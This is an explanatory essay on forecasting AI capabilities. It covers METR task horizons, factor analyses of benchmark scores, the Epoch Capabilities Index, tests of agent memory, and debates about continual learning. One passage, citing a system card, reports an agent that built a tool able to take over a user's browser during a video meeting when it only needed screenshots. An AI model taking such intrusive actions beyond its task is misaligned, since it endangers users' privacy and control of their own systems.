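In early 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares this with about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast was much too conservative.

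On a seven-month doubling trend, going from five hours to 12 should take almost nine months, so the new model was about six months ahead of the trend. That would be a small discontinuity, far short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts looked for. It may not have been a discontinuity at all, because the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 hours to 66. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only estimates of how long humans would take.

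METR's November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as both rapidly improving and harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially and that the length of task leading models can complete has been doubling every four months. At that pace, if the hazard rate is constant, models would reach 99% reliability on a given task about two years after reaching 50%, instead of four.

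Horizons on test suites may also overstate what agents can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those horizons directly. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than test tasks, which also makes whole freelance projects harder for agents.

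## Whether AI ability divides into separate skills

The missing-piece argument assumes that AI ability divides into separate skills, so a model can lack one while having the others. This assumption may be wrong. If one underlying ability drove performance on everything, a model that reasoned well would soon remember well too, and no skill could lag far behind. Researchers have looked for such an ability by comparing the scores of many models on many tests.

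### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that account for the differences between test-takers' scores. A general factor is one that accounts for most of the differences across many tests. Suppose four AI models take four tests and get these invented scores out of 100.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Reading | Memory of past sessions |
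|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 80 | 5 |

A statistician first rescales the tests so that each counts equally, then works out how closely each pair agrees. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation is 0.89 for maths and reading, 0.87 for maths and coding, and 0.73 for coding and reading. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how widely scores spread. Here the weights are nearly equal, and this one number accounts for 89% of the variance in the first three tests. (Strictly, this is principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that many of the studies below use.)

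All four models have the same score on the memory test, so the test contributes nothing to an analysis of differences between them. For the same reason, the method cannot detect a skill that every model lacks. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a missing piece.

A sudden gain in the missing skill could even look like general progress. Suppose a fifth model scores 100 in maths and 90 in memory. The memory score has jumped from 5 to 90 in one release, yet its correlation with the maths score across the five models is fairly high, at 0.71.

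### One factor or several

Early results suggested that AI has several distinct abilities. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together these accounted for 82% of the variance. Comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51, so they partly overlapped. With only 29 models the statistical fit was poor, but a second method gave much the same three groups.

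*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found a stronger general factor. Across 77 models and eight tests, one component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and three for about 97%. Within each family of models, the main component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, using only simpler tests and models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is evidence against abrupt progress, since agent tasks combine several skills and GPT-4's results could have been a surprise. But the method could predict only abilities that the weaker models already had to some degree.

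Later studies mostly find that a single factor accounts for most of the variance in models' test scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that it accounted for 75% across 156 models and ten tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, put the figure at 90% for 19 models and five tests, and cited a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% across 591 models. In people, the equivalent figure is typically 40–60%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 review of such work, describes a failed attempt to sort tests by the ability each was supposed to measure, after which the researchers settled for a general factor and one mixed factor.

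The percentages depend heavily on which models and tests are included. A sample with both tiny and huge models will produce a large general factor, because the huge ones are better at nearly everything. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that covered most of human intelligence, and nobody has done the same for AI. Burnell and colleagues warn that different tasks might reveal different factors.

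### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reduces a model's performance to a single number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from education, where examiners may need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

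C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model should score 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the table of scores, without using the models' sizes or release dates. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same general improvement therefore raises the score more than twice as much on the steeper test.

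Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* shows that the index predicts scores close to the real ones. Epoch AI also reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different tests, and the figure is similar whether or not the tests cover the same subject.

Even with a good fit, scores on particular tests can rise abruptly. For example, on an imaginary memory test with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.21, a model at 150 on the index would score 1%, a model at 160 would score 11%, and a model at 180 would score 89%. Memory could therefore go from useless to good while the index rose at a constant pace. We would also get little warning from the index, because when scores are near zero, we can tell that a test is hard but not how hard it is.

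The index could also miss a jump in a single skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the method to detect rapid accelerations in AI progress. A sudden gain across most of the 41 tests would be easy to see, but a gain on only one or two would barely move the index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very good in their own field.

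### What produces the general factor

A general factor could reflect a real shared ability, but there are simpler explanations. Two unrelated skills will be correlated across models if both improve every year. Models are also trained on overlapping collections of internet text, so they may have the same knowledge and the same gaps.

To test the effect of growth over time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and analysed only how far each model's score was above or below the line. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so growth explains part of the pattern but not most of it. The rest may reflect model size rather than shared ability, since companies release small and large models in the same month, and the large ones tend to be better at everything.

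Krakauer also found that the general factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length appeared. This could mean that abilities are separating, but the later group contained only four models. Scores on older tests were also nearing the maximum, which leaves smaller differences for any factor to explain.

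After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. When five tests contribute about equally to a general factor, removing it forces the average remaining correlation to about −0.25 for any set of models, so the negative values don't show that improving one ability harms another. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition maths still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming problems, which suggests a modest division between hard reasoning and routine execution.

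Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve performance on all of them at once. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers pay to improve them all. A missing piece is much more plausible in the contingent world, where a skill can stay weak because nobody knows how to train it.

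Epoch AI's own data offer weak evidence for the contingent world. In an analysis of tests created since 2023, the main component accounted for only about half the variance. A weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models good at agent tasks from models good at vision and very hard maths. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that work evidently did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

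Other studies show that training can improve one ability without improving the rest. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. *Sloth* (2024) predicts test scores from a few underlying skills instead of directly from model size. It treats following instructions as a separate skill, which instruction training raised strongly in every model family the paper shows.

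The largest of these studies supports a structure between a single general ability and entirely separate skills. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six tests. Treating the tests as unrelated gave the worst fit. A general factor plus a separate factor for each test best predicted held-back answers, though its average error was only slightly lower than that of a single factor (0.21 against 0.23). Many of the models were modified copies of a few originals, so the sample was less varied than its size suggests.

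### Ten abilities scored separately

Hendrycks and colleagues took the opposite approach. They started with a list of ten abilities and scored each one, whether or not the scores rise together. The table compares GPT-5's scores with those of GPT-4, released in 2023. The maximum score of ten represents the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
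| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seven of the ten scores rose and three did not change. Memory storage stayed at zero while reasoning rose from zero to seven. A general factor would not reveal this gap, since both models have the same memory storage score.

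But memory storage accounts for only 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. Some of the other gaps may not matter for a particular job, as with musical judgment in accounting.

GPT-4's scores also count against a strict version of the multiplicative rule. It scored zero for four of the ten abilities, so if every task needed all ten, it would have failed every task. But it scored well on knowledge and fairly well on reading and writing, and it earned four points for mathematics despite earning none for on-the-spot reasoning. Many tasks evidently don't need every ability, although Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts.

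The number of missing pieces also depends on how finely someone divides the list of skills. Fourati breaks down GPT-5's working memory score into full marks for text, half marks for combining different media, a quarter for images and zero for sound. An office assistant that handles only text would have no gap in working memory, but one that has to follow spoken meetings would have a serious one.

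In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving memory storage no more weight than speed. The scores are also more than a year old, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so the table is better evidence of how gaps closed in the past than of which gaps remain.

### Uneven ability

Researchers often call AI ability "jagged", meaning that models do some difficult things easily and fail at some easy ones. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ability inversion" for models that do well on expert-level questions but make mistakes in counting or simple symbol manipulation. Such inversions should be rare if models' skills built on one another as people's do.

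Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such weaknesses with tests psychologists use to study people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that cannot contain one. The researchers gave AI models a full record of their earlier moves, so they did not need to remember anything. People scored about 0.90 out of 1 without this record and 0.98 with it, so their main difficulty was remembering. Several models scored near zero on the harder picture version even with the record. When the researchers added text to the pictures, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information about the state of the game.

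This looks like a small missing piece. GPT-5 could already plan its search but could not reliably work from pictures alone, and text made up for that weakness. A general factor can easily hide such a weakness. Among the same models, scores on a set of picture puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard tests, though the researchers tested just ten.

AI systems may have other gaps that nobody has measured. Fang and colleagues sorted 15,934 research papers on language models by the abilities they studied, using 14 broad categories. About a fifth of the papers dealt directly with reasoning, while six of the categories each appeared in fewer than 2%. A list of missing skills drawn from popular tests will therefore be incomplete.

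### Many small skills behind a smooth curve

Steady overall progress could also consist of many small jumps. A model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power. The quanta hypothesis, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, is that the model is learning a long series of separate skills, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most useful ones first, and there are so many that the individual jumps aren't visible in the loss curve.

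Suppose a model learns skills in order of usefulness, and the first removes one unit of error, the second a quarter, and the k-th 1/k². A model with ten skills has about 6% of the original error left, and a model with 100 skills has about 0.6%. Ten times as many skills leave about a tenth of the error, which makes a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The hundredth skill removes only about 1% of the error that remains when the model learns it, which is too small to notice on the curve. But if a job depends on that skill, the model goes from failing at the job to doing it.

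The hypothesis therefore allows for sudden gains on single tasks but makes a sudden gain across all tasks unlikely. It is less informative about long-term memory, because loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can predict most text without remembering what happened at work last week.

These units have been hard to find inside a network. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have to search for quanta after training, and that what they find often doesn't match any skill a person would recognise. The hypothesis also usually treats skills as independent, whereas the missing-piece argument is about skills that depend on one another.

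Besides studying the order in which models learn tasks, Liu and colleagues recorded the activity inside a model as it did different tasks correctly. Tasks with similar patterns of activity tended to improve at similar times. By combining the learning curves of similar tasks, the researchers could predict the curve of a composite task they had left out, accounting for 68–84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. This suggests that related skills rely on some of the same internal mechanisms and improve together. But the researchers excluded tasks whose scores hardly changed during training, mostly ones involving letter reversal, so the result doesn't cover the tasks that most looked as if they were waiting for a missing piece.

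### Whether the gaps close together

So far, most AI abilities have improved together while a few have not improved. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven abilities improved and memory storage did not, which is roughly the pattern the missing-piece argument depends on. But two other abilities also failed to improve, and most of the seven still fell short of full marks, so adding memory to GPT-5 would have removed only one of several obstacles.

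Comparing two models released more than two years apart cannot show the order in which the gaps narrowed. Reasoning may have improved in one step when developers began training models to think at length, or a little with every release. An overall average cannot show which happened, because it can look the same in both cases.

Separate scores for successive models would be more useful. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates the index separately for fields such as software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. If one field's index regularly jumped while the others did not change, that would be evidence that gaps close one at a time. However, each field draws on many skills. It would be better to score models on the ten abilities every few months, using tests hard enough that new models do not get full marks and sensitive enough to detect the first small gains in memory.

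Even that record would show only when each skill appeared, not how much it made the others more useful. To measure that, researchers have to improve one model's memory, change nothing else, and compare its success on whole tasks before and after.

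## What tests of long-term memory show

In 2026, several research groups gave the same model the same tasks with and without memory of earlier sessions. Memory helped enormously when the agent had no other way to get the information it needed. When the agent could work out the information again from the available files, memory usually helped only a little and sometimes did harm.

### Where agents keep information

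Training stores patterns from huge amounts of text in a model's parameters, or weights, and the model draws on them whenever it runs. Conversations with users don't change the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on AI memory, compares this to a form of amnesia in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. Information in the weights is also harder to inspect and edit than text, according to *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods. For example, a firm can't simply delete an outdated fact about a client from the weights.

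The context window is the text a model can process at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tools. The model can use all of it without searching. Models process text as word fragments called tokens, and a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 300 pages. Some windows now hold a million tokens, but a large software project can be several times that size. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) notes that models tend to neglect the middle of a long window. The window also empties when the session ends.

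A scaffold can save text outside the model and copy parts of it into the context window when the agent needs them. The simplest store is a note file. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes memory files as notes the model reads at the start of a session or writes during one. A note file fails if the agent never writes down the important fact or never opens the file. Summaries take up less room, but *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) points out that they permanently remove details. A searchable database can hold many more records, and a search retrieves the few that best match the agent's current situation. The search may miss the right record or return one that only looks relevant.

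Storage space is rarely the problem with long-term memory, because saved text takes up very little. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Stratum*, calculate that a billion tokens take up about 4 gigabytes as searchable text, but about 300 terabytes in the form that a 70-billion-parameter model uses to hold its context window. Garg, Song and Kolhe (2026), in *MemFail*, divide the failures of memory systems into errors of summarising, storing and retrieving. An agent can also retrieve a true record and then misuse it.

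### What an agent loses during a month-long project

Suppose an agent spends a month rebuilding a firm's invoicing software, with a new session each day and no notes. On the first day it finds two login modules that do the same job, and a manager tells it to use the newer one. The next morning, the agent can still see its edits to the code but has no memory of the manager's instruction. When it needs a login module for another page, it doesn't know to use the newer one.

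In the second week, the agent tries a faster way to calculate tax, discovers that it gives wrong results for foreign customers, and undoes the change. The failed attempt leaves no trace in the files, so the agent may repeat it a few days later. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) likewise distinguishes saved edits, which preserve a repair, from notes, which can preserve why the agent chose it, which alternatives failed and which tests it still has to run.

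The firm adds a note file and automatic summaries. During a long session in the third week, the context window fills up and the scaffold replaces the morning's work with a summary. The summary keeps the rule that every invoice must show tax but omits the exception for charities. In the fourth week, the manager decides to keep the old login module after all. The notes now contain both the original decision and its reversal, and an agent that retrieves only the original will follow an outdated instruction.

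### Tests of recall

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment much like the login example. Researchers built a small software project with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. One session recorded the decision, and a later one had to choose a module. Agents without memory called the choice a tie, guessed, and chose the wrong one every time, while agents with memory never did. The result was the same for a leading model and for Haiku, a smaller one, because neither could work out the team's decision by reasoning, but both could read it from a single line in a note file.

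Sehgal and colleagues had a Claude Sonnet agent investigate eight real bugs from two software projects and leave notes on each. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, then started with an empty context window and had to name the file that caused the bug. It succeeded in 6 of 24 trials when it could only search the code, and in 21 of 24 when it could also search the notes. The notes also cut the amount of text it typically had to read by more than three-quarters.

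This is a large effect, but Haiku was diagnosing bugs that Sonnet had already solved, so the notes could contain most of the answer. A long context window could also replace the notes. With the whole project in its window, Haiku succeeded in 14 of 16 trials, the same rate as with notes, but used almost four times as many tokens per attempt. The projects fit in the window only because they were small.

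Recall becomes less reliable as the history grows and facts change. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tested models and memory agents on histories covering between a week and three months, and penalised them for relying on outdated facts. Accuracy generally fell as the period got longer. On questions that required reasoning about remembered facts, scores were low throughout, and 11 of the 14 systems did worse on the three-month histories than on the week-long ones.

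### Tests of useful work

Agents that do well on recall tests can still do badly at work that depends on what they recall. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in which each session depends on earlier ones. In one, an agent buys a camera and must later choose a lens that fits it. In another, it plans a group trip as more travellers join, each with their own requests, such as a hotel rated higher than a friend's. Memory systems that get nearly full marks on standard recall tests completed few of these tasks. Average success ranged from 9% to 20%, and no system could plan the group trips.

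Some of these agents had the full record of earlier sessions in their context window, and adding an external memory did not consistently improve their performance. Lost information therefore can't explain all the failures. He et al. found that agents sometimes failed to remember information and sometimes had it but failed to use it. The models tested, such as GPT-5-mini, are well behind the best current ones. The main comparison also did not include an agent with no memory, so it cannot measure how much memory helped.

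*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did include one. The researchers gave a coding agent real tasks from 12 software projects. The agent first worked through earlier tasks from the same project while one of five memory systems saved what it learned, and then attempted a new task. They tested 133 hard tasks, which the agent had usually failed without memory, and 50 easy ones, which it had usually solved. The table shows the average success rates across the five memory systems.

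| History in memory | Hard tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 94.0% |
| Related tasks only | 39.9% | 94.9% |
| Related and unrelated tasks | 38.8% | 93.5% |
| Longer project history | 40.0% | 93.3% |

The best system reached 42.6% on the hard tasks. If the 50 easy tasks are typical of the 211 the researchers drew them from, memory raised average success across all tasks by only one to two percentage points, from about 71%.

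These averages combine larger effects in both directions. On the hard tasks, agents with memory succeeded in about 12% of cases where they would otherwise have failed, and failed in about 7% where they would otherwise have succeeded. Some of those changes are due to chance, so Chen and colleagues read failed attempts at tasks that the agent had always solved without memory. They found 115 in which a memory had visibly misled the agent. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program, sometimes after correctly identifying which file to change.

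With the complete record of its earlier work instead of a condensed memory, the agent needed about a third fewer steps than it did with no history. Its success rate on hard tasks was no better than with the memory systems, and on those tasks it had to process 2.5 to 5 times as much text. The success rate alone does not reflect the saving in steps, which an employer might value.

One explanation for such small gains is that memory systems save or retrieve the wrong things. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested this with 111 coding tasks, chosen because a record of earlier work had already helped one model solve them. When researchers gave the same records to five other models, four solved between 1.1 and 4.5 percentage points more tasks and the fifth did not improve. All of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers then tested four existing memory systems, which had to find useful experience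 themselves. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system, the agent did no better than without memory.

Memory can also make an agent worse. *AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 707 tasks in simulated homes, shops, games and puzzles. The model solved 388 without memory of earlier tasks, 312 with a system that saved routines from past successes, and 441 with the researchers' own system. Their system rates each piece of stored advice by whether the actions that followed it worked, and drops advice that the agent stops retrieving. It also adds planning tools, so memory may not account for the whole gain. The success rate rose from 33% to 77% on planning puzzles but fell slightly on shopping and science tasks.

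Under the multiplicative and weakest-link rules, a better memory can never reduce success. But in practice, an agent with added memory must also judge whether an old record applies to a new situation. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) reports that showing an agent everything in its memory at every step helped less than showing it only what it needed at that moment.

The gains are often larger when a single task is too long for the context window. In *HyMem* (2026), removing the component that tracks goals and progress lowered success by 9.0 percentage points on a test of difficult web searches and by 18.6 points on a test of general assistance. In *BrainMem* (2026), adding memory raised a household robot planner's success from 64% to 76%. When asked to rinse a lettuce, the planner without memory kept turning the tap on and off and never put the lettuce in the sink.

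### Memory in products

By 2026, memory across sessions was a standard feature of Claude and ChatGPT. These products summarise a user's conversations into a profile and add it to the context window when a new conversation starts. Coding products vary more. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents and found that five kept memories across sessions and five did not. OpenAI's Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions and combines them, Google's Gemini CLI saves rules it has learned, and OpenCode saves the whole session so users can resume it.

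Some models gain more than others from the same kind of memory. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that access to saved files improved the model's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it did for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) relays an Anthropic engineer's account of another test, in which each question came in a separate session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes but rarely consulted them. Opus 4.7 checked at most a third of its answers, while Fable 5 checked up to 73% and turned what it learned into rules for later questions. This is a second-hand report of an informal test, but it suggests that models became better at using memory over several releases.

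Even the newer model did not always check its memory first. In one case in Anthropic's system card, a user asked Claude to improve a website, and Claude needed screenshots. It built a tool that could have taken over the user's browser during a video meeting. Much later, it found a note in its memory about the user's preferred method, which worked on the first run.

This model scored above the long-term trend on Anthropic's index of general ability by about as much as its predecessor had, and the company concluded that ability was still rising at a roughly constant rate. But a jump in a single skill might not show up in this index or in Epoch AI's. Sales and user numbers would also be hard to interpret, because developers often change several things at once. Besides using notes better, Fable 5 was better at coding and vision, and it had new safeguards and a new price.

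### How far memory is a missing piece

Partial memory already provides some benefit. Note files prevent some repeated mistakes, condensed histories help with some hard coding tasks, and full histories save steps. Improvements in memory will therefore add to these benefits, as in the example of the office assistant's diary.

The coding tests may still understate the value of better memory. Their tasks come with a written problem description and all the code, and agents could solve most of them in a single session. A month-long job depends more on conversations, abandoned attempts and changes of plan. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) found that as a long task continues, early constraints and preferences drop out of the context window, so later decisions depend more on recall. One of the memory systems it tested did markedly worse in the later stages.

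The Slay the Spire result also supports the idea that memory and other skills are complementary, since the stronger model gained more from its notes. But on shorter tasks, a stronger model may have less to gain from memory. *VibeMemBench* found that the same record could help a weaker model and harm a stronger one.

The closest case to a missing piece comes from the game's sequel. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that leading models had repeatedly failed at it. Agents began to win after researchers stopped showing them a growing log of past moves and instead gave them a fresh, organised set of information for each decision. The improvement came from the scaffold and did not require a new model. It helped the agent keep track of a single game, which is different from remembering last month's work.

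An agent that reasons well and can use its tools fails a task purely for lack of memory when the task depends on information it once had and cannot find again, such as a spoken decision, a client's preference or the reason for abandoning an earlier plan. Good notes can fix many of these failures. They help less with tasks like the group trips, where the agent has to combine many remembered requests, or with projects where a new instruction implicitly replaces an old one.

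## Learning on the job

An AI assistant could keep flawless notes and still be no better at its job after six months than on its first day. Good employees learn which drafts their boss likes, find quicker ways to do routine work and stop making their early mistakes. Continual learning would let AI systems improve in the same way, and some people expect it to make them much more valuable.

### Patel's case

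Dwarkesh Patel set out this view in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had probably spent more than 100 hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips to share and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these tasks are short and involve only language, and so ought to suit a language model. He still hired people for the work because, unlike the models, they got better at it.

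Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone to a succession of students. Each student plays once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the next has to play well after reading notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn this way, because people learn the saxophone by playing, listening and adjusting. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its suggestions became useful after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but the next session started from nothing. Claude Code, which summarises long sessions, would often undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

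The analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words. An editor may struggle to explain why one clip is funnier than another, while a firm can write down that a client's invoices need an order number. Patel accepts that summaries work better in software engineering, where much of the work is already text. Accounting probably falls in between.

In the June essay, Patel estimates that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He also predicts "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once someone solves continual learning, but he expects a broken early version to come first and give plenty of warning. He gives even odds that AI will learn white-collar work as easily and quickly as a person by 2032.

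By December, Patel was putting more weight on gradual arrival. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel answers that people are valuable because they don't need a training programme built for each laboratory's way of preparing slides. Every job includes many such tasks, and they change from day to day.

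The December essay also predicts that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but that models will still lack other abilities needed to automate all knowledge work. If so, continual learning is one of several missing pieces, and adding it would bring only part of the gain.

### Replies to Patel

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that many of these failures come from how people use the models. If a model picks up Patel's style after four paragraphs, he could begin every session with past corrections. A programmer could explain an improvement in a comment beside the code, where the model would see it before making changes. A saxophone teacher working under the same conditions as an AI user could send in the same student, in the same mental state, as often as necessary.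 Employers spend years training people, but few put comparable effort into training an AI assistant. Mowshowitz agrees that continual learning is unsolved, but these methods, if they work, would provide some of its value before it is solved.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the difference between how people and models learn is one of degree. People learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning does something similar, but models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example. Both weaknesses are shrinking, so on his account there is no single moment when a model starts to learn like a person.

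Greenblatt also objected that other weaknesses usually mattered more than the inability to learn on the job. In mid-2025, agents could not match software engineers who had three hours for a task, typically because the agents were confused or bad at acting over many steps. This objection has weakened as agents' time horizons have lengthened. As the other weaknesses shrink, learning becomes a more plausible bottleneck.

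Other replies leave more room for a sudden change. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that the limitation might hold until someone discovers "a magic trick", as happened when developers applied reinforcement learning to written reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expects AI systems to speed up AI research. In that scenario, developers retrain models on data from real work every week and eventually every day. The steps are small but so frequent that an employer might experience them as a jump.

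In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI may not need to learn on the job, because broad training and a context window of a million tokens may be enough. A model with a window that long could read months of a firm's correspondence before starting work. Amodei regards lengthening the window as an engineering problem rather than a research problem, which would make progress easier to predict.

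### Why models do not simply keep training

The obvious way to make a model learn from its work is to keep updating its weights after release, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training badly damages old skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of learning at work, traces the problem to 1989 research on networks that learned one task after another.

A model with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

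answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 1, so the model gives the correct answer of 2 for an old problem with inputs (1, 1). A new problem has inputs (1, 0) and a correct answer of 3. Training on this problem alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The model now solves the new problem but gives 4 for the old one. If training alternates between the two problems, the weights settle at 3 and −1, which solve both.

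Replay, which alternates old and new examples, requires developers to keep the old examples and pay to process them again. Other methods limit how much the weights that matter most for old tasks can change, or leave the main network unchanged and train a small set of extra weights for new tasks. These methods reduce forgetting, but the developer still needs training data.

Ordinary work provides little detailed feedback. A director may say only that last month's accounts were wrong, leaving an AI assistant to work out which of several hundred decisions caused the problem. A person can often learn from one such remark, while a model usually needs many examples. An assistant that misjudged its own work could even train itself to repeat its mistakes.

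The gain would also be less abrupt if each lesson still took a lot of computation. In a comment on the June essay, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. A model that learned as much as a person from the same experience and the same amount of computation could therefore train for the equivalent of more than 3,000 lifetimes, and would quickly become superhuman. Greenblatt thinks models will probably learn this efficiently only after AI can do AI research by itself, and that they will first make up for inefficiency with more data and computing power.

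### Learning without changing the weights

Current agents mostly avoid catastrophic forgetting by keeping their weights fixed. The simplest method is to keep the whole history of the work in the context window. Models can learn a lot this way, but the computation required grows quickly. If each of 100 jobs adds 10,000 tokens and the agent rereads the full history once per job, it processes about 50 million tokens in total, compared with one million if it starts afresh each time. Caching reduces the computation needed for rereading, but the history eventually outgrows the window.

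The main alternative is for an agent to store its experience as lessons, programs and routines, and retrieve them for later tasks. The agent can still forget, but in a different way. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found that old and new experiences compete for the limited space in the context window. An old lesson may therefore be missing from the context when the agent needs it, even though it is still stored intact.

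An agent can also retrieve a lesson for the wrong type of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested an agent on 12 rounds of code repair with several recurring types of task. The researchers kept the learned skills the same and changed only which tasks the agent could retrieve them for. This change determined whether a skill that helped with one type of task improved or harmed overall performance.

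Much of what agents save is too specific to use again. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) studied an agent playing puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent wrote its own programs as it played, but only 33 of 630 references to them came from a later task than the one they were written for. Most programs contained details of the current level and stopped working when the level changed. The agent never revised its notes. Its worst error was carrying a fixed number into a level where the number was wrong. It eventually fixed this by making the program require a new value each time, a small example of turning one experience into a general method.

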